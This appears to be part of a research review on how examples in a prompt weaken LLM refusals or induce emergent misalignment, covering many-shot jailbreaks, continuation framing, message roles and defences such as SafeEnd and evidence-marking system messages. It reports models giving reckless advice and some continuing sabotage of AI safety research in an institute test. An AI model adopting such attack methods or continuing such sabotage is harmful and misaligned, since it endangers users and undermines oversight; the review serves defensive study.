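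Examples in a prompt might work the same way, weakening refusal while the model still recognises the harm, but none of these experiments tested Dai and Patel's mixtures. The experiments' results would also not explain the difference between Llama and Gemma, because it concerns how a model words a refusal after the answer has begun. Recognising a harmful request, refusing it, and choosing the form of the refusal may therefore be partly separate, even though they look like one decision from outside.

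### The dispute over topic and context length

Dai and Patel's controls suggest that the harmfulness of the requests in the examples matters more than their topic. Two earlier studies reached different conclusions about topic. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that harmful examples on varied topics increased compliance on a topic that none of them covered, while examples on one narrow topic did not. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues found little difference between harmful topics and concluded that context length mattered most.

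The two groups may disagree partly because they asked different questions. Anil and colleagues tested whether compliance spreads to a topic missing from the examples, which is where variety should help most. In Bayesian terms, examples on a single topic fit an assistant that complies only on that topic about as well as one that complies with everything, while varied examples favour the assistant that complies with everything. Kim and colleagues compared sets of examples on different topics without separating covered topics from missing ones, so both results could be correct.

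Another difference is that Kim and colleagues took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones with a model that had no safety training. Kim and colleagues suggest that new examples might have more influence because the tested models had not been exposed to similar material before. If so, variety might matter only when the examples are new to the model. Neither study varied the source and the topic together, so this remains a guess.

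Kim and colleagues also included an instruction in their main tests that encouraged the models to comply, which could have raised compliance for every topic and hidden differences between topics. They used only 50 test queries, so a compliance rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Using the same queries for every topic makes comparisons between topics more precise than this, but the tests could still have missed moderate differences.

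Dai and Patel's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that context length is nearly all that matters. With 64 examples, Gemma's compliance rose from 51.1% when a quarter of the examples were harmful to 68.3% when three quarters were. The number of examples and the limit on their length stayed the same. The same general trend appeared with the rewritten harmless requests, where lengths were matched more closely.

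The studies disagree even more directly about harmless examples. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Llama models complied at least as often after harmless examples as after harmful ones, but Dai and Patel found that harmless examples lowered compliance in Llama-3.1-8B. The extra instruction may again explain the difference. When a prompt starts by telling the assistant to comply, the helpful answers that follow can look like examples of obeying that instruction, when they would otherwise look like ordinary assistance.

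Training may matter too. Kim and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B resisted harmless examples and was more vulnerable to harmful ones, while instruction training reversed this pattern. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo was also vulnerable to harmless examples, but this weakness disappeared at the next stage of training. General training in helpfulness may therefore create the weakness in some models.

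A longer prompt can make a model refuse more often or less often. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave harmful tasks to models that could use tools and added as much as 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less. GPT-5 refused nearly as often as before.

A lower refusal rate did not necessarily mean more harm. With 200,000 added tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete the harmless tasks, and its performance on harmful ones also fell sharply. Some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may likewise have come from confusion, since its success on harmless tasks fell by half. Counting only refusals, as Dai and Patel do, doesn't show whether a model that stopped refusing was still able to help.

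## When narrow harmful examples produce harmful advice on other subjects

In Dai and Patel's experiments, the final request was always harmful, but a model can also give harmful advice when the user asks something innocent. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro how to cope with feeling isolated after a move abroad. After eight example answers that gave reckless advice on a different subject, the model told the user to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. When the same eight answers appeared as excerpts from documents, it replied that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

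The reckless reply is a case of in-context emergent misalignment, in which a few harmful examples on one subject in the prompt cause a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### Weakened refusals and fine-tuning

A model may stop refusing dangerous requests without starting to give terrible advice about loneliness, and the reverse may also happen. Researchers therefore need to measure refusal and misalignment separately, as the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does for fine-tuned models.

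The term "emergent misalignment" comes from research on fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security course. The model had apparently learned from what the code implied about its author as well as from the code itself.

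The effect of fine-tuning lasts from one prompt to the next, though it can be hard to detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The figure was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in the training data. A harmful answer that appears only with a certain prompt can therefore come from the model's training. To attribute it to the examples in the prompt, researchers have to test the same model without them. When Liu and colleagues tested Gemini without the examples, none of its 256 answers was misaligned.

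The two effects may also spread differently. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave the most harmful answers to questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The average correlation between a question's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.75. For unmodified models with eight malicious answers in the prompt, it was +0.43. But those eight answers were replies to general questions, and the researchers seem to have still measured distance from the insecure code, so there was little reason to expect the harm to concentrate around code that the prompt didn't contain.

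### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

Liu and colleagues took their harmful answers from public datasets of risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each of these two subjects, they drew ten separate sets of eight answers. In the demonstration version, each answer followed the user question it belonged to, and the prompt ended where the assistant's next answer would go. In the document version, the same answers appeared, word for word and in the same order, as snippets to consult, without the questions. Gemini answered 64 questions on a wide range of topics for each set and version, which gave 640 answers per version for each of the two advice subjects.

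Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent answers stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned, so both versions had the same denominator. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Answers | Finance, demonstrations | Finance, documents | Sports, demonstrations | Sports, documents |
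|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 questions | 30.6% | 0.6% | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| 35 unrelated questions | 28.6% | 1.1% | 31.4% | 1.4% |
| Sample rated by people | 31.3% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.3% |

The gap between demonstrations and documents was 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. It was positive for all ten sets in both subjects. If the presentation made no difference, all ten gaps for a given subject would have the same sign 2 times in 1,024.

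Some of the 64 questions were about quick money, physical risk or medical safety, where a harmful answer might be close in subject to the examples. Liu and colleagues therefore removed every question related to money, physical or operational risk, health, crime or people in acute distress. The remaining 35 covered subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing, and the gap hardly changed. The gap was positive for 21 of these questions after the finance examples and 22 after the sports ones, so the effect was broad but far from universal. Because several of the 35 were variations on the same question, the researchers also gave equal weight to each of 16 groups of similar questions, and the gaps were still 27.9 and 27.0 points.

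Another test used 35 new questions and four layouts, including a plain transcript and a machine-readable format. The gaps ranged from 51 to 68 points. The questions came from a set designed to bring out particular character traits, which probably explains the higher rates.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier work in which misalignment rates changed substantially when researchers rescored the same answers with another judge or threshold. Liu and colleagues had two people rate 320 of Gemini's answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. The raters disagreed on only six, which a third person settled. Opus, the model judge, flagged 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and about 1% of the others. It was therefore somewhat lenient, but it didn't create the gap.

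The subject of the examples also mattered. False beliefs produced a gap of about 16 points. In the smaller experiment, which used one set of examples per subject, bad medical advice led to misaligned answers 4.7% of the time, compared with 40% for finance. This is mildly reassuring for a developer whose prompt contains a few poor medical answers, although it doesn't measure how much those examples might harm the next medical answer.

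### Harmful content and a reason to continue it

Demonstrations and documents differ in features such as the question-and-answer layout, the heading above the documents and the open space at the end. To find out which of these mattered, Liu and colleagues presented the same eight financial answers in eight ways. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, out of 128 for each version.

| Presentation | Misaligned answers |
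|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

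The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label gave the model a reason not to imitate the answers. Documents had no effect until the prompt included a request to continue, and then they had the largest effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the results depend on continuation framing, presenting text as behaviour to carry on rather than information to consult. A prompt can do this with an explicit request or, less strongly, with a series of demonstrations that the model has to extend.

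A request to continue might also lower the quality of answers regardless of what the documents contained. To check this, Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful advice with sound advice on the same subject. Their first set of sound answers was only about half as long as the harmful ones, so they wrote another set that matched the length of each harmful answer to within two words. Length can affect such comparisons. In fine-tuning experiments, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately after training on good examples, but differences in response length largely explained the apparent recovery. The table gives the matched-length results on the 35 unrelated questions, with 70 answers per cell.

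| Documents | Request to continue | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Sound | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sound | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only harmful documents combined with a request to continue had a substantial effect. Neither the documents' length nor the request alone can explain it.

However, the harm doesn't have to be visible in any single example. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B with questions and answers containing true facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace and taste in music, without naming him. After about six facts, the model often identified itself as Hitler. With more facts, its average alignment score on 38 other questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names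 produced essentially no change of character. On the Bayesian account, the facts about Hitler point to a speaker whom the model already associates with harmful views. Liu and colleagues' claim that harmful content is necessary therefore seems too strong if it refers to individual examples.

The form of fine-tuning data also affects how far the harm spreads. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training on documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas training on artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Neither study varied the form of examples in a prompt.

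### Assistant turns and tool output

A model's answers may also depend on whose behaviour it is continuing. Liu and colleagues put the same harmful answers either in earlier assistant turns or in the output of a tool the model had supposedly called. The last user message either asked the model to continue in the same way or didn't. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the 35 trait questions, with 105 answers per cell.

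| Model and examples | Assistant turns, no request | Assistant turns, request | Tool output, no request | Tool output, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The researchers measured the effect of message role by taking the increase in the rate that the request caused with assistant turns and subtracting the increase it caused with tool output. For Grok, the difference was 34.3 points for finance and 17.1 for sports. For Gemini, it was 2.9 points and zero. Gemini followed both kinds of message, while Grok largely resisted tool output. In one case, Grok recommended executing all criminals after harmful assistant turns, but after harmful tool output it declined to continue the pattern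 and recommended rehabilitation. Grok's differences were no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, so the evidence for them is weaker than their size suggests.

On the same 35 questions, demonstrations written out as text with a blank space at the end had produced rates of 53% to 68% in Gemini, while real assistant turns followed by a neutral last message produced less than 5%. The two experiments differed in other ways, but a few bad replies earlier in an ordinary chat may be much less dangerous than the headline result implies.

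Other research confirms that message roles can affect how a model treats identical text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. On a set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the errors, but it pointed out 93% of them when the same claim also appeared in a user message. Part of the improvement may have come from repeating the claim separately, and different roles helped most on different tasks. The experiment also didn't test whether models copied harmful behaviour.

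The UK's AI Security Institute came closer to testing continuation in realistic work. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, it gave Claude models task histories in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. The test covered only whether models continued the same misconduct in the same task, so the results don't show that harm spreads to other subjects.

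### Models and prompts without the effect

The large gaps came mainly from one model. Liu and colleagues also compared demonstrations with documents in five other well-known models.

| Model | Examples | Demonstrations | Documents | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0.0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0.0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0.0% | 128 |
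| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32 for each subject |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32 for each subject |
| Qwen3.5 | Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32 for each subject |

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers. This rules out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not a small one. If 5% of a model's answers were misaligned, a run of 32 independent answers would still contain none about 19% of the time. A rate of 1% would usually go unnoticed in a test this size, but could still harm many users of a popular assistant.

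Open models showed no consistent gap either. Liu and colleagues tested seven Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion weights, some with as many as 128 examples. Most refused or became incoherent instead of imitating the reckless advice. In a separate experiment, however, another open model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave misaligned answers 20.3% of the time when the prompt explicitly asked it to continue the harmful pattern.

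More examples did not strengthen the effect in Gemini. With the financial examples, about 40% of coherent answers were misaligned after two, four or eight examples, 27% after 16, and 8% after 64. Refusals became more common as the prompt grew. Gemini may have detected a problem in the long series of reckless answers, but the researchers used only one collection of examples, so the choice of examples or the length of the prompt could also explain the decline. With the false-belief examples, the rate was 14% after eight examples and 13% after 64. Two bad examples can therefore have a larger effect than dozens, which is the opposite of what a developer might expect from research on harmful compliance.

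The effect was also weaker when harmful text reached the model through a search. Liu and colleagues built a collection in which half the documents were harmful, and gave Gemini the eight that best matched each question. On financial questions, 1.0% of its answers were unsafe when the prompt presented the documents as evidence, and 18.8% when it included a request to continue their behaviour. For sports, the figures were 2.6% and 54.5%. These unsafe answers were on the same subject as the documents, however. On the 64 broad questions, seven of 256 answers were misaligned when the request followed financial documents, compared with none without the request, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction.

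### A system message that marks text as evidence

If the effect depends on the model treating the harmful text as behaviour to continue, telling the model to treat that text as evidence should reduce the effect. Liu and colleagues tested this on Gemini with two kinds of user message, one that directly asked the model to continue the harmful pattern and one that also claimed false authority for it. They added a system message that described the harmful block as untrusted evidence, and left the user messages unchanged.

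| User message | Finance, without and with the system message | Sports, without and with the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 53.3% → 0.0% | 49.5% → 0.0% |
| False authority | 40.0% → 0.0% | 56.2% → 0.0% |

Each of the four conditions with the system message had no misaligned answers in 105 trials, so the true rate in each could be as high as about 3.5%. Gemini could still use the untrusted text when the system message was present. In a related test with the system message, it had to find a code that appeared only in that text, and it succeeded all 64 times.

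Opus may have missed some failures in these later experiments. In a further sample of 80 answers from the tests of roles, system messages and search, a human rater confirmed all 14 that Opus had marked as misaligned and found 20 more. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so these counts don't give Opus's general error rate. All 20 came from prompts that asked the model to continue harmful behaviour or were designed to make it do so. The rater found no misaligned answers among the 12 sampled with the protective system message, so the true reduction may have been larger than the table shows.

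The result is still narrow. The system message both described the text as evidence and carried more authority than the user's message, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Liu and colleagues also used fixed user messages, so they did not test against someone who knew about the protection and kept rewording a message until it worked.

Other models may give a system message less weight. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as two different ways to name the fields in a file. When an instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later message, every Qwen model followed the later message in most cases. Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the earlier instruction only about 6% of the time. The two GPT-OSS models followed the earlier instruction in most of the conflicts where they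 followed either one. Liu and colleagues' system message also came before the text it was meant to control, so a developer can't assume that it would protect a different model. But the conflicts that Laddha and colleagues tested were mostly between harmless choices, and a model may give more weight to a warning when the alternative is harmful.

### Ordinary instruction following

A model that gives reckless advice after a request to continue reckless behaviour may simply be following instructions. Such a model should give good or bad advice depending on which it was asked to continue, and this is the pattern in the experiment with harmful and sound documents. Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary instruction following predicts this result, and they don't claim to have identified a mechanism.

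Some of their other results also support the objection. When they replaced the examples with a written description of a misaligned character, 68.8% of Gemini's answers were misaligned in the financial version and 42.2% in the sports version. Harmful documents with a request to continue had produced similar rates of 66.4% and 53.9%. The examples may therefore work mainly by showing the model what kind of character to play.

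Berczi and colleagues accept much the same interpretation of their own experiment. After a reader reported that Llama had described the facts about Hitler as clues to somebody's profile, they replied that persona induction through examples "is largely role-play". They had seen models infer that the user wanted them to adopt a character, and then infer which one. They still consider the effect important because many of the models also adopted the character's behaviour on other subjects.

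The objection is weaker for the original comparison between demonstrations and documents, because neither version explicitly asked the model to continue anything. Eight examples followed by an open space could reasonably count as an implicit instruction, since few-shot prompts are meant to work this way. But that doesn't explain why Gemini treated the instruction as "give reckless advice about everything" when "give this kind of financial advice" fitted the examples just as well.

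The last user message to Grok contained the same request whether the harmful answers were in assistant turns or tool output, but Grok usually complied only when they were in assistant turns. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the objection either. A model that followed instructions but had learned to discount tool output could behave this way, so the result narrows the possible explanations but doesn't rule out instruction following.

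In GPT-OSS-20B, Liu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with the combination of harmful content and a request to continue. Steering the model away from this pattern lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%. But steering in random directions gave rates between 6% and 22%, so the pattern may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

The advice is equally bad for the person who asked about loneliness under either explanation, but the explanation affects what we can conclude about the model. If Gemini was playing a character that the prompt had suggested, its answer is weak evidence of any lasting tendency to harm people. Researchers could test this directly by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the examples apply only to financial questions. If the model was just following instructions, its advice about loneliness should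 return to normal. If the advice remained reckless, the examples would have an influence that the instruction could not easily limit.

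## Testing for the influence of examples and reducing it

To find out whether the trivia examples removed the warning from an answer about two medicines, a developer can start by asking the same question several times without the examples. If the warning is just as rare, the examples probably weren't responsible.

Removing the examples also shortens the prompt and takes away the earlier turns of the chat, which can greatly change how the model behaves. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026), seven open models completed up to 20 ordinary tasks with simulated tools, such as email and banking software, before receiving a harmful request. All seven acted safely more often after 20 tasks than at the start of a session, by 9 to 52 percentage points. To find out why, Sun and colleagues replaced the earlier requests, the earlier responses or both. The table shows how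 often Llama-3.3-70B acted safely.

| Earlier requests | Earlier responses | No earlier turns | 20 earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 24% | 62% |
| Real | Short and agreeable | 25% | 86% |
| Real | Empty | 24% | 75% |
| Empty | Real | 25% | 49% |
| Unrelated text | Real | 24% | 26% |
| Empty | Empty | 24% | 57% |

Twenty pairs of empty messages produced most of the gain that came from 20 real tasks. A tester who compared the real tasks only with an empty chat would have attributed the whole gain to the tasks' content. The empty messages didn't help every model, so a tester can't subtract a standard amount for them.

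Usefulness should also be measured alongside safety. Short, agreeable example replies raised Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate from 5% to 92%, but also led it to answer in plain text instead of calling its tools. Its accuracy on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 78% to 50%, so some of the safety gain probably came from calling tools less often.

### Changing one feature at a time

The quiz developer can extend the comparison of astronomy and cookery examples by writing each set once with short answers and once with long ones, to separate the effect of topic from that of length. The warning should be less common after both short sets if length matters, and after both sets on one subject if topic matters.

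People often lengthen an answer by adding conditions and exceptions, so a model might learn from long examples to be careful rather than to write more. The developer therefore needs another long version of the examples in which the extra words give only background, such as the sun's diameter. Both long versions should be the same length, as Liu and colleagues' harmful and sound advice were. If the warning returns only after the version with conditions, length alone did not cause it.

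The developer should vary the order of the examples between trials, since the last one may have the most influence. The developer should also draw several sets of examples, in case one odd example produces the whole effect. When the number of examples varies, each longer prompt should contain all the examples from the shorter one. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) built their prompts this way in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, so a change in results between 10 and 12 examples could not come from replacing the first 10.

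Before reading any answers, the developer should write down the warning that each question needs. A judge who doesn't know which examples were in the prompt can then mark whether each answer includes the warning, while a program counts the words. Comparing only answers of equal length could hide the effect if short examples remove warnings by making answers shorter.

### A worked test with 200 questions

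Suppose a tester has 200 safety questions, and the answer to each must include one warning. The model answers every question twice, once after six short examples and once after six long examples that ask the same questions as the short ones.

| | Warning after short examples | No warning after short examples |
|---|---|---|
| Warning after long examples | 94 | 46 |
| No warning after long examples | 10 | 50 |

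The difference is (46 − 10) / 200, or 18 percentage points. If b and c are the two counts where the results differ, and n is the number of questions, the approximate 95% interval is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The square root is √(56 − 6.48), or about 7.04, which gives a margin of 6.9 points and an interval of about 11 to 25. If the length of the examples made no difference, each of the 56 changed results would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 46 to 10 would happen about once in 800,000 tests.

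Asking the same questions in both conditions makes the test more precise. The warning appeared in 70% of answers after long examples and 52% after short ones, a difference of 18 percentage points. If these rates had come from two separate groups of 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 9 to 27 points.

This interval accounts for variation between questions but not between sets of examples. Suppose the tester repeats the experiment with five pairs of example sets and gets differences of 30, 25, 18, 12 and 5 points. The average is still 18, but the interval for the average across all such pairs is now about 6 to 30. The tester should also ask each question twice after the same examples, to see how often the warning appears or disappears by chance.

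The result would show that the short examples made the model less likely to include warnings. Ignorance probably wouldn't explain most of the 46 cases, because the model gave the warning after the long examples. But the result wouldn't show that the model was indifferent to users, since imitating the length of the short examples would be enough to make it leave out warnings.

The tester could learn more by adding a second set of 200 harmless questions, each calling for one useful but unimportant detail. If short examples raised the omission rate by 40 percentage points for these details but only 18 for warnings, the model would be somewhat less prone to drop warnings. If both rates rose by 18 points, the model would be dropping warnings as readily as minor details, though it might still be doing so because it was imitating the examples. Neither figure would measure how often real users miss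 a warning, because the tester chose the questions.

### Balanced examples and safety demonstrations

The easiest remedy is to choose better examples. The quiz developer could add the question "Can you eat rhubarb?" with the answer "The stalks, yes, but the leaves are poisonous." This is still one-line trivia, but it shows an answerer who is brief and careful. On the Bayesian account, it should weaken the link between brevity and carelessness. It adds a few tokens to the prompt and may add some unnecessary conditions to the quiz. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. A balanced mix of labels restored accuracy in Liu's tests, and adding one refusal to Hua and colleagues' examples raised safety with a small loss of depth. Nobody seems to have tested one-line examples with warnings.

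Safety demonstrations are examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, proposed putting one or two of them before the user's message. They treat the model as a mixture of a safe writer and a harmful one, with weight λ on the harmful writer. If each refusal favours the safe writer by a log-probability of at least Δ, then this many refusals bring the expected harm within ε of the safe writer's:

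k ≥ (1/Δ) × [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

If λ is 0.1, ε is 0.05 and Δ is 2, all invented values, the result is about 1.9, so two refusals are enough. Wei and colleagues did not measure Δ in real models, so the formula can't predict how many examples a particular model needs, though it explains why a few could work.

On prompts designed to weaken refusals, two safety demonstrations cut harmful answers from 20% to 2% in GPT-4. In Vicuna, an older open model, they cut harmful answers from 60% to 4% in one test but only from 59% to 48% in another. Scores on general tasks hardly changed, and answers took at most about 2% longer.

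Later tests were less encouraging. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on plain unsafe requests. With safety demonstrations, three models answered a smaller share of the requests and three answered a larger share. The share fell from 31.5% to 26.0% in Phi-3.5-Mini, for example, and rose from 28.0% to 35.0% in Mistral-7B. Some of the changes were tiny, since one percentage point is only two or three answers. The models also refused most of these requests without demonstrations, so the demonstrations had less room to help than in the earlier tests.

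The demonstrations also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice health questions from 53% to 36%, while the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it is a reason for the quiz developer to test medical answers before adding refusals to the prompt.

Sun and colleagues used a stronger version, with 20 harmful requests and short refusals before each test. This raised safety rates to between 90% and 99% on their own benchmark, but on another set of harmful tasks, Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 63% to 22%. They suggest that the pattern of refusals confused the model, but they didn't establish how.

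Twenty ordinary tasks that the model had completed itself raised the same model's rate from 63% to 85%. They also improved safety in every other model on that test, while tool use barely changed on average. Sun and colleagues recommend 5 to 10 such tasks at the start of a session. This uses some computation and context space, and the evidence comes only from open models using tools. The researchers did not try mixing ordinary tasks with a few refusals, which would be closer to a balanced set of examples.

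### One safe example at the end

In real models, the weight of a refusal seems to depend on where it appears, whereas Wei and colleagues' formula gives it the same weight everywhere. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one fixed pair, a harmful request and an explicit refusal, after the user's message, just before the model answers.

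After 32 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 63.5% of the test requests. This fell to 58.0% with the safe pair at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. This pattern is consistent with Dai and Patel's finding that the latest examples influence compliance most. The small drop with the pair at the start may also help explain why ordinary safety demonstrations, which usually come first, had little effect in the same study.

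SafeEnd also worked on larger models. After harmful examples, it lowered the rate from 10.2% to 4.5% in GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the methods of weakening refusals that Chen and colleagues tried, it lowered the average rate from 76.7% to 2.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to an answer.

Chen and colleagues explain this as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. Each harmful example slightly shifts the model's internal representation of the query, as training on that example would, and the final refusal shifts it back. As the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16, they saw the representation move from the region of harmful requests towards the region of harmless ones.

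One problem with the second half of the explanation is that these models carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A refusal placed after the query can't change how the model represents the query's tokens. It can affect only what comes after it, including the start of the answer. The defence may work simply because the most recent reply in the context is a refusal. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compare the representations just before the answer when the prompt includes the safe pair and when it includes a harmless pair of the same length.

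It is also unclear what makes the model answer the user's question rather than the request in the added pair. It evidently does so most of the time, since scores on maths and general knowledge hardly fell. But the added pair would be closer to the answer than the user's own examples, and the main tests did not check whether the model still followed the format of those examples.

### Fine-tuning on long runs of harmful examples

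A developer who controls the model's weights can train it to stop following such examples. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. In some, an assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user many times in a row, then behaved properly in its final reply. Others were ordinary conversations or exercises in continuing a number sequence, included to preserve the model's normal skills.

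They then tested the model with up to 48 bad examples. On new harmful questions of one kind used in training, the share of appropriate answers rose from about 55% to 98%. On questions from two other collections, it rose from 71% to 99% and from about 79% to 96%. For insults, it rose from about 4% to 98%. Removing role markers from users' text before it reached the model also helped, and combining the two methods generally gave the most protection.

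The result contradicts Anil and colleagues' finding that training doesn't slow a model's learning from further harmful examples. After Ackerman and Panickssery's training, further examples no longer made a harmful reply more likely in three of the four collections. In the fourth, the likelihood still rose with further examples, but more slowly.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the more varied layouts of their training conversations. Scale may also matter, because they tested one small model with a context of about 8,000 tokens, while Anil and colleagues tested larger models with hundreds of examples. It is therefore still unclear which result holds for leading assistants. Rylan Schaeffer, one of Anil's co-authors, reports more success with modifying the prompt, which in one case reduced the rate of harmful answers from 61% to 2% without any training.

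### Safety prompts that describe a role or a task

Developers often combine examples with a safety instruction, and the combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of system prompt. The role-based prompt began "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", and the task-based one began "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses". They tested each prompt alone and with three ordinary examples, such as a question about the capital of France. The table shows the share of safe answers to 3,120 prompts designed to weaken refusals, and the change in percentage points after adding the examples.

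| Model | Role-based prompt | Change with examples | Task-based prompt | Change with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | +4.3 | 96.0% | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | +1.0 | 93.1% | +4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5% | −0.4 | 92.7% | −9.7 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6% | +0.6 | 96.5% | −21.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 90.8% | −5.0 | 77.4% | −4.9 |

The same examples thus raised the role-based prompt's score by as much as 4.3 points with one model and lowered the task-based prompt's score by as much as 21.2 with another. Wang and colleagues report average effects of +2.0 for the role-based prompt and −6.6 for the task-based one. The −6.6 is the average for all five models, but the +2.0 matches the average for only the three models that improved. Across all five, the role-based prompt's average change was +0.1. Averaged over four sets of test questions, the changes were −0.6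 for the role-based prompt and −3.0 for the task-based one. The examples therefore seem to have hurt the task-based prompt more, but there is little evidence that they generally helped the role-based one.

The proposed explanation is that examples of a helpful assistant reinforce the role by adding evidence for the same latent concept, whereas examples in a task-based prompt draw attention away from the instruction. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so more text can leave less weight for any one sentence.

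The second part should apply to both prompts, since they are about equally long and both come before the examples. Wang and colleagues argue that a role in the first few tokens keeps its influence, but the task-based instruction starts in the same place. They also say refusal examples did more damage because they were longer, yet the refusal they print is slightly shorter than the ordinary example. They acknowledge they didn't measure attention.

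Another result counts against dilution as a general rule. Sun and colleagues added an instruction to put safety first and refuse harmful requests, and it still worked after 20 completed tasks. With the instruction in place, Qwen3-4B's safety rate rose from 68.9% at the start to 86.9%. Those tasks added far more text than three short examples, though of a different kind.

Each kind of prompt had only one wording, so the difference may come from particular words rather than from whether the prompt describes a role or a task. A better test would use several wordings of each, several sets of examples and unrelated text of the same length. Until someone runs it, the practical lesson is to test a safety prompt together with the examples that will accompany it.

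### Over-refusal and useful learning from examples

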